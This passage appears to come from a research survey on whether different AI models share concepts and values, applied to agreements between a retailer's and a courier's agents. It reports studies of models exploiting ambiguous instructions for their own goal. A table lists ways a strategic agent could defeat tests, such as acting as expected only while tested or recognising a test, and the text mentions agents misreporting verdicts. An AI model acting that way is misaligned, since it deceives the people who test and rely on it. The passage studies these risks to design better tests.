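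Autoencoders also miss rare concepts that a model clearly has. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the London boroughs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for only about 60% of them, even with an autoencoder of 34 million features. They estimate that finding a dedicated feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Autoencoders are therefore least complete for rare concepts, where models might disagree.

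Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, provide a way to estimate how much of the mismatch comes from the tool. They studied four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. When they trained separate autoencoders and paired each feature with its best match in another model, the median correlation between the two features' strengths was 0.45. The same procedure on two autoencoders for a single model gave 0.77. Instability of the tool therefore accounts for part of the mismatch, but probably not all of it. (The figure of 0.77 comes from only one pair of autoencoders.)

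They then trained one autoencoder with a single list of 32,768 features for all four models. For each token, it selects each model's 128 strongest features. On average, 59 of these were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The overlap was about nine tenths as large for rare content words. Features whose strengths did not correlate across models were mostly rare, but they made up only 3.4% of the features measured and 0.1% of all selections. Only 24 features were active in just one model.

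This is encouraging, but the training method favors features that work for all four models, so a concept found in only one model may never get a feature. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also describes a shared autoencoder for several model families. For a typical feature among the 590 examined, the texts that activated it most in two models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.57, which means the models shared roughly 73% of each one's top texts.

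Ognev and colleagues compared models that had already read the rare word, so their results are compatible with the divergence between Pythia copies. Recognising an unusual word is much easier than predicting that it will come next. Reading is also closer than prediction to what the retailer's and the courier's agents do, though neither study measured whether models reach the same verdict.

### Concepts that only one model has

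Some differences between models are real and affect their decisions. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared four pairs of image models. For each kind of object, they split a model's representations into ten concepts, then tested how well a linear map could predict the strength of each concept from the other model's representations. Most predictions were fairly good, with correlations above 0.6. But in three of the four pairs, one model relied heavily on some concepts that the other model's representations predicted less well.

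In photographs of barbells, for example, the model ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction from another model, ViT-S, was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. The two models are about equally accurate overall, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to use a pink square as a clue to a species of duck and another to ignore the square. The method correctly found almost no match for the pink square concept and good matches for others. They also replaced concept strengths in one model with the values predicted from the other. For important concepts, poor predictions changed the model's decisions. ViT-S may still represent the lifting hands in a form that a linear map can't recover.

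Individual language models also have concepts of their own. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on two models at once. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so the researchers reserved some features for each model alone. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Changing the strength of these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

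On artificial data with known answers, the new design found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false alarms too. The three examples are more convincing than the average reserved feature because steering confirmed them. None of them concerns a rare topic. They probably reflect how each developer trained its model. If so, more text about the same topics would not remove the difference.

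### Larger models and looking things up

A defender of convergence can reply that rarity is a temporary problem. A word that occurs once in a billion tokens appears 300 times in a training set of 300 billion tokens and 15,000 times in one of 15 trillion. An agent can also look up a word it doesn't know.

For single words, the evidence mostly supports this reply. The larger Pythia copies reconverged faster, and the four billion-weight models kept most of their overlap on rare words. Claude 3 Sonnet had learned every London borough, and current models are far more capable. But these studies didn't test whether two of today's largest models would reach the same verdict on a rare case.

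Retrieval helps when the agents lack a fact. If a customer's order contains an uncommon drug, both agents can find out that it treats epilepsy if they use reliable sources and notice that they need to search. An agent that mistakes the drug for a brand of shampoo won't look it up. Once both agents know what the drug is for, they still have to decide whether "sensitive" covers every medicine or only those for serious conditions.

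### Rare combinations of common words

More data and better retrieval help less when every word is common and only the combination is rare. Disputes over agreements probably involve such combinations more often, since people write both the terms and the records mostly in ordinary language. Suppose a customer leaves the note "Away until Friday, please use the porch". Every parcel has an address, and many notes say where to leave the parcel. But a subcontractor who sees both the note and the address could learn which house is empty and for how long. The retailer's agent might withhold the note for that reason, while the courier's agent might treat it as a routine delivery instruction.

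Combinations of properties quickly become rare. If three independent properties each occur in 2% of records, all three occur together in 8 records per million. A courier with 100,000 deliveries a year would see fewer than one such record a year on average. Ten times as much data would raise that to about eight, but adding a fourth independent property that also occurs in 2% of records would make the combination 50 times rarer.

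A model can represent a combination of concepts it has never seen together. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Two models that share the common features could therefore represent the same rare combination, but only if they combine the features in the same way.

The barbell example suggests that models sometimes disagree on rare concepts. Hands and barbells are both ordinary things to see in a photograph of someone lifting weights, but only one of the two models clearly represented them together. The Pythia copies also suggest disagreement, since they were most alike when they had learned only how common each token was, and grew apart when they began to use context. The Pythia evidence is weak, though, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not test rare combinations separately, and the larger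 copies later became more alike again.

So two agents could agree that neither an address nor a date of return is sensitive on its own, yet disagree about a record that contains both. Testing them on single words or single features would not reveal the disagreement.

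## Whether models agree on abstract and value-laden concepts

Some terms refer to things that can't be photographed. Huh and colleagues list one example, which they credit to their reviewers, as a counterexample to their own hypothesis. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in an image.

Huh and colleagues add that such gaps between images and text may not matter much in practice, because CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks even though its training keeps only what images and captions have in common. That result is relevant to tasks like sorting photographs, but an agreement about free speech would depend on the information CLIP leaves out.

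The example also concerns images and text, whereas the retailer's and the courier's agents both learned from text. Their models' training text probably included a great deal about free speech, with long arguments over what it protects. Both models have the information, but they may still have learned different things from it.

### Abstract terms and value-laden terms

A term is abstract if you can't see or touch what it refers to, and value-laden if applying it depends partly on what matters or is acceptable. "Freedom of speech" is both, so a disagreement about it could come from either property. "Cousin" and "multiple of seven" are only abstract, since nobody's values affect whether 21 is a multiple of seven. "Weed" is only value-laden. You can see a dandelion, but whether it is a weed depends on what somebody wants from the lawn. The retailer and the courier can check a delivery deadline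 against a clock, even though a deadline is abstract. A parcel is a physical object, but they could still disagree about whether a dented corner makes it damaged.

Two agents can disagree about what a value covers or about how much it matters. Suppose the companies agree to treat customers fairly when parcels go missing, and one customer reports his third missing parcel this year. The retailer's agent considers it fair to refund him like anyone else, while the courier's agent considers it fair to ask him for evidence first. They disagree about what "fair" covers, and a more detailed definition could settle the dispute. Now suppose both agents judge that fairness requires a refund, but the courier's agent refuses because it has spent its budget for the month. They disagree about how much fairness matters, which a more detailed definition could not settle.

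An agent that gives fairness little weight is hard to tell from one that understands fairness differently, because it may call its own refusal fair. A researcher can separate the two by asking the agent to label an action as fair or unfair when nothing depends on the answer, and then giving it a choice in which the fair option would leave it worse off.

### Abstract words

The evidence doesn't support the expectation that models trained on text do worst on abstract words, which they can't connect to anything physical. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, don't refer to a particular sense or body part. Six are about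 the senses, such as how much you experience something by smelling it, and five are about movement.

The researchers checked whether a model agreed with a person less than another person would. They found no credible sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement, so the models were weakest on physical experience. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, showed no credible sign of lower agreement on any of the seven general scales.

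These results compare kinds of question rather than kinds of word, since people rated both "flower" and "justice" on every scale. To test the effect of a word's abstractness, Xu and colleagues sorted the words from most abstract to most concrete and compared groups of 100. They found no credible overall effect on how well models matched people, though models may have done better on concrete words when the question was about the senses.

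The study measured verdicts, in the form of ratings, and compared models with people. If two models' ratings correlate with people's average ratings at *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation between the models is at least

*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings. Two models at that level must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. At 0.5, the lowest value that Xu and colleagues call strong, the minimum is −0.5, so two models could both resemble people and still disagree with each other. Models would probably agree much more than these minimums require, because they tend to share errors.

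When psychologists ask people to list the properties of an abstract noun, people mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments with 21 models and found a large and consistent difference from people, though the difference was smaller when the models only had to rate words. The study also found internal features related to such properties in Google's Gemma models, so a model may represent a property that it doesn't mention. Because the difference from people was consistent, it is not evidence that the models differ from one another, but two agents could share a concept that differs from the customer's.

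Human languages offer another test, because their vocabularies developed partly independently. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, checking whether words that are close in meaning in one language have translations that are close in another. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, ahead of words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured objects. "Seven" belongs to a system in which each word's meaning depends on its relation to the others, which leaves little room for variation even though you can't point at seven as you can at a river.

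Lewis and colleagues (2023) found evidence in the other direction in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 speakers of those languages, and found that concrete meanings varied less across languages than abstract ones. Both findings can be true, because abstract words include both "half" and "honour", and an average over all of them hides differences between the two kinds. Both studies compared representations of words across human languages, not across models that had learned the same language. If the findings also apply to models, "two failed attempts" is a safer term for the retailer and the courier than "reasonable effort", although both are abstract.

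Some words have both a neutral sense and a value-laden one. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* used brain activity to identify which concept English and Mandarin speakers were thinking about. Mandarin speakers interpreted "equality" more in its mathematical sense than English speakers did. The samples were small, and the difference could come from culture, the particular participants or an imperfect translation. Parties to an agreement can fix this kind of difference relatively easily by stating which sense they mean.

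*Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* concludes that different models' translations agree less as concepts become more abstract. It measured how similar the models' English versions were for sentences containing 20 central concepts from the Confucian *Four Books*. The average scores for each concept ranged from 0.734 to 0.802. But the most consistent group includes the words for virtue, righteousness and benevolence, which are abstract and value-laden, while the words for "ruler" and "people" scored lower. Whether a word has an established English equivalent probably matters more than how concrete it is. The scores are only indirect evidence about single concepts because they reflect whole sentences, and two models can use the same English word without applying it to the same conduct.

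### Moral concepts inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for five moral concerns inside models: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from moral foundations theory in psychology, which explains moral judgment by several distinct concerns instead of by harm alone. The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights in two versions each, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions.

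They found a direction for each moral concern by contrasting about 200 short scenarios with others, much as Huang and colleagues found steering vectors. They then ran the model on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far along the direction each post lay.

In all seven text-prediction models, posts about a concern lay further along its direction than comparison posts. The distance between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post about a concern such as fairness would score higher than a comparison post 55% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So every model represented all five concerns, but some only weakly.

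Instruction training then changed the models in different ways. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but reduced the separation for all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also pushed the models' representations along each direction and measured the effect on their answers to a moral questionnaire. The same relative push had a larger effect after instruction training on the smaller Llama model and Mistral, and a smaller effect on the Qwen models. If the retailer's agent uses Llama and the courier's uses Qwen, instruction training may have weakened any match the two models had gained from similar text.

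A model could also represent a value in the abstract without recognising it in a particular case. For instance, a model that represents curiosity in the abstract might not detect it in a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, if the story never uses the word. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) tested this in six open models by training probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality and integrity. The probes also responded to stories about concrete events involving the same values. Shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction changed its decisions in concrete situations, but not its interpretation of the abstract descriptions.

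This is good evidence that the models connect abstract values to cases, but weaker evidence that they connect them to the same cases, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and scored every word for relevance. All six sets of probes therefore learned to follow GPT-4o's use of the terms. Their success shows that each model contains enough information to reproduce that use, but not which cases the model itself would count as "equality".

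Both studies measured representations within each model and then compared the results. Neither checked whether one model's direction for fairness, translated into another model, would pick out the same cases there. Few of the experiments on internal similarity compare value-laden terms directly across models. Huang and colleagues compared harmfulness and fairness, and Jiralerspong and Bricken compared political features, but neither experiment tested whether two models apply a value-laden term to the same cases.

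### Three models reading one rulebook

Verdicts are easier to compare. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full April 2025 version to three models from different companies. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with it. All three had the same rules and responses, so any difference in their verdicts came from how they applied the rules.

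In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was not factually accurate. Both judges saw the omission but disagreed about whether "factual" rules it out.

In another case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the response gave a simplified educational example. This time Claude accepted the response and o3 objected, because it lacked a warning that it wasn't professional financial advice. In a third case, a user asked a model to rewrite in modern slang her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal a reasonable way to protect the user's interests, while Claude judged that the user was entitled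 to have her own family's text rewritten.

Overall, Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. These figures and each pair's agreement rate determine how often one judge flagged a response that another accepted.

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Only the first flagged it | Only the second flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
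| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

If the judges had differed only in strictness, like the two agents with identical harm scores and different thresholds, the stricter judge would have flagged everything the more lenient one did, and the last column would be zero. Instead, responses that o3 flagged and Claude accepted made up about 10% of the total, and Gemini and o3 disagreed on 23% although they were almost equally strict. Random variation in each judge's answers could account for some of this. But Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules, so adjusting one judge's threshold would not remove those disagreements.

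All three judges agreed on about 58% of the responses. This follows from the pairwise disagreement rates, which add up to 83.3%. When three judges split on a yes-or-no question, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the judges split on half of 83.3%, or about 42%, of the responses.

The Model Spec results probably understate agreement on everyday cases, because the researchers built the scenarios around conflicts between values. The results also describe models from 2025. Still, parties to a contract usually need an interpretation when a case is difficult. People also find it hard to apply rules like the Model Spec's consistently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues cite a study by Buyl and colleagues in which both human and model annotators had considerable discretion even with detailed rules. They also cite He and colleagues, who compare the ambiguities in such rules to those in statutes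 and propose adapting lawyers' methods of interpretation.

### The same dilemma in different languages

Two agents that run on the same model may still disagree, for instance if the retailer's agent works in English and the courier's in Hindi. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in six languages and asked whether an action was permissible. They compared each model's verdicts with its own verdicts under different prompts.

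For one set of moral dilemmas, speakers of each language supplied the answers counted as correct. The models' average scores, where 1 means a perfect match with most of those speakers, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So the models didn't simply adopt the moral views of whichever community's language they were using. On a Chinese set of dilemmas translated into the other languages, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51.

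The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations written by Qwen-3.5-27B, the best model in the study. Its explanations most often appealed to the consequences of an action in five of the six languages, and to duties in Hindi. Two agents could therefore make opposite decisions and both justify them by their consequences. The models may have scored low in Hindi simply because they understand it less well and so misread more dilemmas.

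Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one explanation for such differences. People who live with unreliable officials may write about bribery in a way that reflects this, and a model may then be more lenient towards a bribe when it answers in their language. Six leading models rated how acceptable various acts were, on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali.

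In the first study, which used 48,128 ratings, some questions named the institution, such as whether it is acceptable to pay an official informally for a permit. Ratings for these questions varied no more across languages than ratings for personal dilemmas. In the second study, some scenarios hinted at the institutional problem without stating it. Ratings for these scenarios varied more across languages than ratings for personal dilemmas, but the main planned comparison, between hinted and explicit scenarios, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

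The differences were also small. Even in the scenario where the languages differed most, the standard deviation across languages was about a third of a point. A single model's answers might vary more across languages, because these figures average over all six models. Some of the smallest differences were on whether a family member should get a job ahead of a better candidate, so answers to value-laden questions don't always differ much by language.

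### Whether priorities converge

The best evidence that models' values become more alike comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which each model preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. From the choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. If a model gives outcome *x* an average value μₓ with variance σₓ², and outcome *y* an average value μᵧ with variance σᵧ², the chance that it chooses *x* is

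*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A large difference in value makes the choice nearly certain, and equal values make it 50–50. This gives each model a list of 500 values, which the researchers compared across models.

The models' lists became more similar as the models became more capable, including across model families. In a separate test with 150 US policy proposals, most models also clustered closely together. Both tests compared the priorities of different models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the main cause, and they note the parallel with the convergence of representations. The trend would also fit the idea that human values are natural abstractions, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

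Part of the trend could come from noise. Smaller models made less consistent choices, while the largest had circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) less than 1% of the time. Inconsistent choices make a model's values harder to estimate, and errors in the estimates make two models look less alike than they are. Suppose two models' true values have a correlation of 0.9, but half of the variation in each model's estimates is noise. The measured correlation would be only 0.45. If a tenth were noise, it would be 0.81. Measured similarity would therefore rise with capability even if the smaller models' priorities were as similar as the larger ones'. The retailer and the courier would still benefit, since consistent agents with similar priorities are easier to deal with.

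Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also measured which values models prioritize, and their results suggest much less convergence. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated requests that put two of them in conflict. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

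Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered these requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, itself one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers used these scales to score the models' answers automatically, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In over 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. But 12 models form 66 pairs, so even if each pair disagreed in only 2% of scenarios, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree in about 74% of them. More informatively, most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios, or nearly a quarter.

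The differences partly followed company lines. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Some other values, such as business effectiveness, did not divide clearly by company, but one model could still express the value 4.5 times as often as another. Claude 4 Opus also identified the values in each answer, so the results depend on how it interpreted answers from other companies' models.

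The findings of the two studies can both be right, because the studies sampled different choices. Most pairs among 500 varied outcomes are probably easy choices on which any two sensible models will agree. The stress test focused on conflicts between two good things. If the values that two models assign have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a bell curve, the models will rank about one random pair in seven differently, mostly pairs whose outcomes have nearly equal values in both models. A choice between protecting a customer's privacy and delivering a parcel on time may well be one of them.

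An agent's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named the option they had valued most only slightly more than 60% of the time. A model that denies valuing people in one country above those in another may also show that preference across many choices, as GPT-4o did. So two agents may both say they treat all customers equally and still make different decisions about them.

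### How often people share a concept

This disagreement would be unremarkable if people disagreed as much. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how often two people mean the same thing by a word. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half compared ten animals, and the other half compared ten politicians.

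Everyone answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of the differences between people weren't due to carelessness. The researchers then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, adding a group only if it explained the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version of an animal concept and a 13% to 33% chance of sharing a version of a politician concept.

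People typically expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, even when almost nobody did. Two negotiators could therefore sign an agreement without discussing a word they understand differently, because neither expects a difference.

People would be less divided over most agreements than these numbers suggest. Marti and colleagues measured which things people consider similar, and two people can disagree about that and still call exactly the same animals finches. Their second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied, is closer to a test of whether people use words for the same things. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but they were divided on whether he is interesting. Most also agreed that he isn't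 humble, so evaluative words don't always divide people.

The study did not include terms like "harm" or "sensitive", so it provides no direct baseline for them. The closest figures come from Meisenbacher and colleagues' work on privacy, in which human raters agreed with one another less than the models did.

Marti and colleagues also cite the US Supreme Court's 1893 ruling that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes. Botanists classify it as a fruit, but the court held that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Shoppers and botanists had classified tomatoes differently for years and didn't need to agree until a tax depended on the classification.

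## What representational similarity can support in an agreement between agents

Similar representations don't establish that the retailer and the courier share an obligation, so they still have to test whether their agents apply the word "sensitive" in the same way. Their models' representations are probably similar if both agents run on general-purpose language models, but may not be if the courier trained its own model on delivery logs.

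Similar representations are only probabilistic evidence of shared concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, a position paper on how people and AI systems could come to share concepts, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) treat matching representations as clues that "do not guarantee" that a model uses human concepts as people do. Two agents whose language models have similar representations will probably agree about most records. But an obligation covers every record to which the word applies, and the companies will argue only about the records on which their agents differ.

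### Fifty actions

Suppose the courier's agent can take 1,000 different actions with customer records, and the two agents disagree about whether 20 of them are allowed. They agree on 98% of the actions, but if the courier's agent takes 50 at random, the companies can expect one dispute.

Now suppose the agent is ten times as likely to choose a disputed action as any other. If *p* is the share of possible actions in dispute and *s* is how many times as likely the agent is to choose each of them, the share of its chosen actions in dispute is

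*q* = *sp* / (1 − *p* + *sp*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *s* = 10, *q* is 17%, or about 8.5 of the fifty actions. With *s* = 100, it is 67%, or about 34. To get back to one dispute in fifty with *s* = 10, the agents could disagree about only 2 of the 1,000 actions, so they would have to agree on 99.8% of them instead of 98%.

Similarity scores contain no information about *s*, which depends on what the agent gains from the disputed actions. An agent can tend toward those actions without looking for loopholes. If its training rewarded successful deliveries, it will tend to give subcontractors more useful detail, such as a note that the customer is in hospital until Friday.

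Some models act on whichever reading of a request favors their own goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one. When the researchers separately asked Llama whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly. It acted on a different reading even though it could identify the user's meaning, so matching concepts would not have prevented the dispute.

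The same researchers tested models on a card game with scoring rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read two ways. They presented each case twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would average half of the available range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged more than half, so it sometimes changed its reading to suit the payoff, though far from always. When both readings led to the same low payoff, the three closed models accepted it 93% to 99.7% of the time. Precise wording therefore removes much of the opportunity to choose a reading for its payoff. These are older models that were explicitly told to maximise something, but a courier's agent will have goals too.

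### Mistaking a different concept for different priorities

When the courier's agent forwards the hospital note, the retailer can't tell from that alone whether the agent put delivery first or didn't count the note as sensitive. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when an observer ignores this difference. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery inside a closed courtyard but doesn't realise she could reach it through an unlocked building. She goes to a fast food restaurant instead, and an observer who assumes she knew about the route concludes that she prefers fast food.

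They give a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the way Alice sees the city:

performance gap ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] · *R* · *D*.

*R* is the largest possible reward. *D* is the largest difference between how the world responds to an action and how Alice thinks it responds. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards relative to immediate ones. The factor in brackets is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9, so a small difference in concepts can matter much more when an agent plans far ahead.

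In a simulated maze based on the example, an algorithm that inferred only preferences confidently chose the wrong goal. An algorithm that also inferred what the walker understood chose the right one, as did 70% of 100 human participants. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second algorithm's and 0.76 with the first's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the first algorithm's mistake is stronger evidence than the correlations. A retailer that treats every forwarded note as bad faith would make the same mistake, while one that always assumes a misunderstanding would be easy to exploit.

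### Where similarity helps

Similarity can reduce how much testing agents need. Suppose two agents disagree about a term in either 1% of cases (a good match) or 20% (a bad one). If a company starts with even odds of a good match, it needs to see the agents agree in 22 cases in a row to be 99% sure of one. If experience with similar pairs of models puts the odds at nine to one, 12 cases are enough. Companies would have to learn those odds by testing many terms on many pairs of models, since a similarity score doesn't provide them.

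Similarity can also make translation easier. Engineers have tested this in *semantic communications*, where a neural network at the transmitter sends a compact representation of something, such as an image, and another network at the receiver interprets it. In *Semantic Channel Equalizer*, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2023) trained one pair of networks to communicate which digit a picture showed and another to communicate whether the digit was odd or even. The odd-or-even receiver was right 94.4% of the time with its own transmitter but only 40.4% with the other pair's transmitter, which is worse than guessing. A set of linear translations, one for each digit, raised the accuracy of the mismatched pair to about 90%, even when the noise was as strong as the signal.

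The translations only had to move a message into the region that the receiver interprets correctly, not match its exact counterpart. That is encouraging for agents that need to reach the same verdicts but don't need the same representations. But the engineers knew the right region for every message because they knew in advance which digits were odd. The retailer and the courier don't know in advance the correct interpretation of the hospital note.

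Even closely related networks need some translation. In *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025) paired one system's transmitter with the receiver of another that differed only in its random seed, and the receiver could not recover meaningful images. Training a small translating network, with about 6,400 parameters, on a few shared examples largely fixed this, probably because the network's design suited the other networks. The examples can come from a public dataset, so neither company has to reveal its own data. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear map worked best of three translation methods tested on several pairs of vision models.

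Language-model agents can exchange internal states too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained adapters that convert the states one model stores while reading into states another model can use. In tests between Qwen models of different sizes, the receiving model solved 82% to 91% of a set of school mathematics problems when it got only the converted states and not the question. It solved 19% to 57% when it got a text message from the sender instead.

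The result generalized less well between models from different developers. When the receiver couldn't see the question, states converted from Mistral to Qwen beat text on the three benchmarks used in training but did worse than text on three others. An adapter may therefore work worst on unfamiliar cases, which are also likely to cause disputes. Each new pair of models also needs its own adapter.

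Finally, similarity can help the companies decide what to test first. They could compare the two models' representations of records related to each term and start with the terms for which the representations are least similar. If the companies can test only 20 of 200 terms, this is probably better than choosing them at random.

### Testing one term at a time

To rely on "sensitive", the companies need evidence about that word. They could combine four tests.

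| Test | What a pass would show | Access needed | How a strategic agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | The agents rarely disagree on ordinary records | Verdicts only | Give the expected verdicts during the test and use its own later |
| Borderline cases | The agents draw the line in nearly the same place, where tested | Verdicts, and people to write the cases | Do the same, or steer the cases away from the ones it wants to exploit |
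| Transferred probe | The courier's model contains information that separates records as the retailer's does | Internal states of both models | Keep the information but ignore it when acting |
| Intervention | The concept affects what the agent does in the test | Ability to change internal states as the model runs | Recognise the test and decide on another basis afterwards |

The certification test of Schoenegger and colleagues can be used to check the agents on fresh cases. It records both agents' verdicts in a public ledger so that outsiders can check them. A term passes if the upper confidence limit on the rate of contradictions is below a chosen threshold. Both agents must also give a definite verdict on a minimum share of the cases, which makes it harder to pass by staying neutral. With no contradictions in *k* cases, the 95% upper limit is about 2.7 / (*k* + 2.7). The companies would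 therefore need 52 agreed cases to certify a term at a 5% threshold, and 268 at 1%.

"Sensitive" passed their test with a threshold of 6%, but the share of disputed actions among those an agent chooses could be much higher. If 6% of the available actions were in dispute and the courier's agent were ten times as likely to choose a disputed action as an undisputed one, 39% of its chosen actions would be in dispute.

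The test cases should be whole records, because two agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". The companies also need to repeat the test after every model update. When Schoenegger and colleagues changed how one simulated agent used a term without retesting it, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

Testing borderline cases can reveal disagreements between agents with fewer records. Suppose the agents disagree about 2% of records, all of them in the most doubtful tenth. The companies would have to check 149 random records for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, but 14 if they drew them at random from that tenth. Each company should also write cases for the other's agent, because an agent may be confident about records that the other company would dispute. The companies still need the random sample of all records to estimate how common disagreement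 is overall.

The retailer trains a probe to predict what its own agent will judge "sensitive". The companies then transfer the probe to the courier's model with a linear map, as Sadeghi and Becker did, but keep its threshold as well as its direction. If the probe marks the hospital note as sensitive but the courier's agent says it isn't, the agent may have a different threshold for "sensitive" or may be misreporting its verdict. The map may also be poor, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate.

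Developers of closed models often don't allow access to internal states. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) suggests using an embedding of the agent's written response instead. That may be enough for passing information between agents, but for an agreement it would mostly measure what the agent wrote, which the companies can already read.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether one agent uses the content of another's message. In the experiment, two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and one sent the other a message made of four vectors. The receiver answered 80.8% of questions correctly with the right message and 46.8% when it was swapped for a message from a different question, so the receiver was using the content.

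The companies could likewise replace the courier's internal state for the hospital note with its state for an order of socks. If the agent then forwards the note, the state influences its decision. As a control, they should swap the states of two equally sensitive records, which should not change the decision. Without internal access, they could change "in hospital" to "at the office" in the note and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the illness affects its decision, but the test doesn't show which internal concept is responsible.

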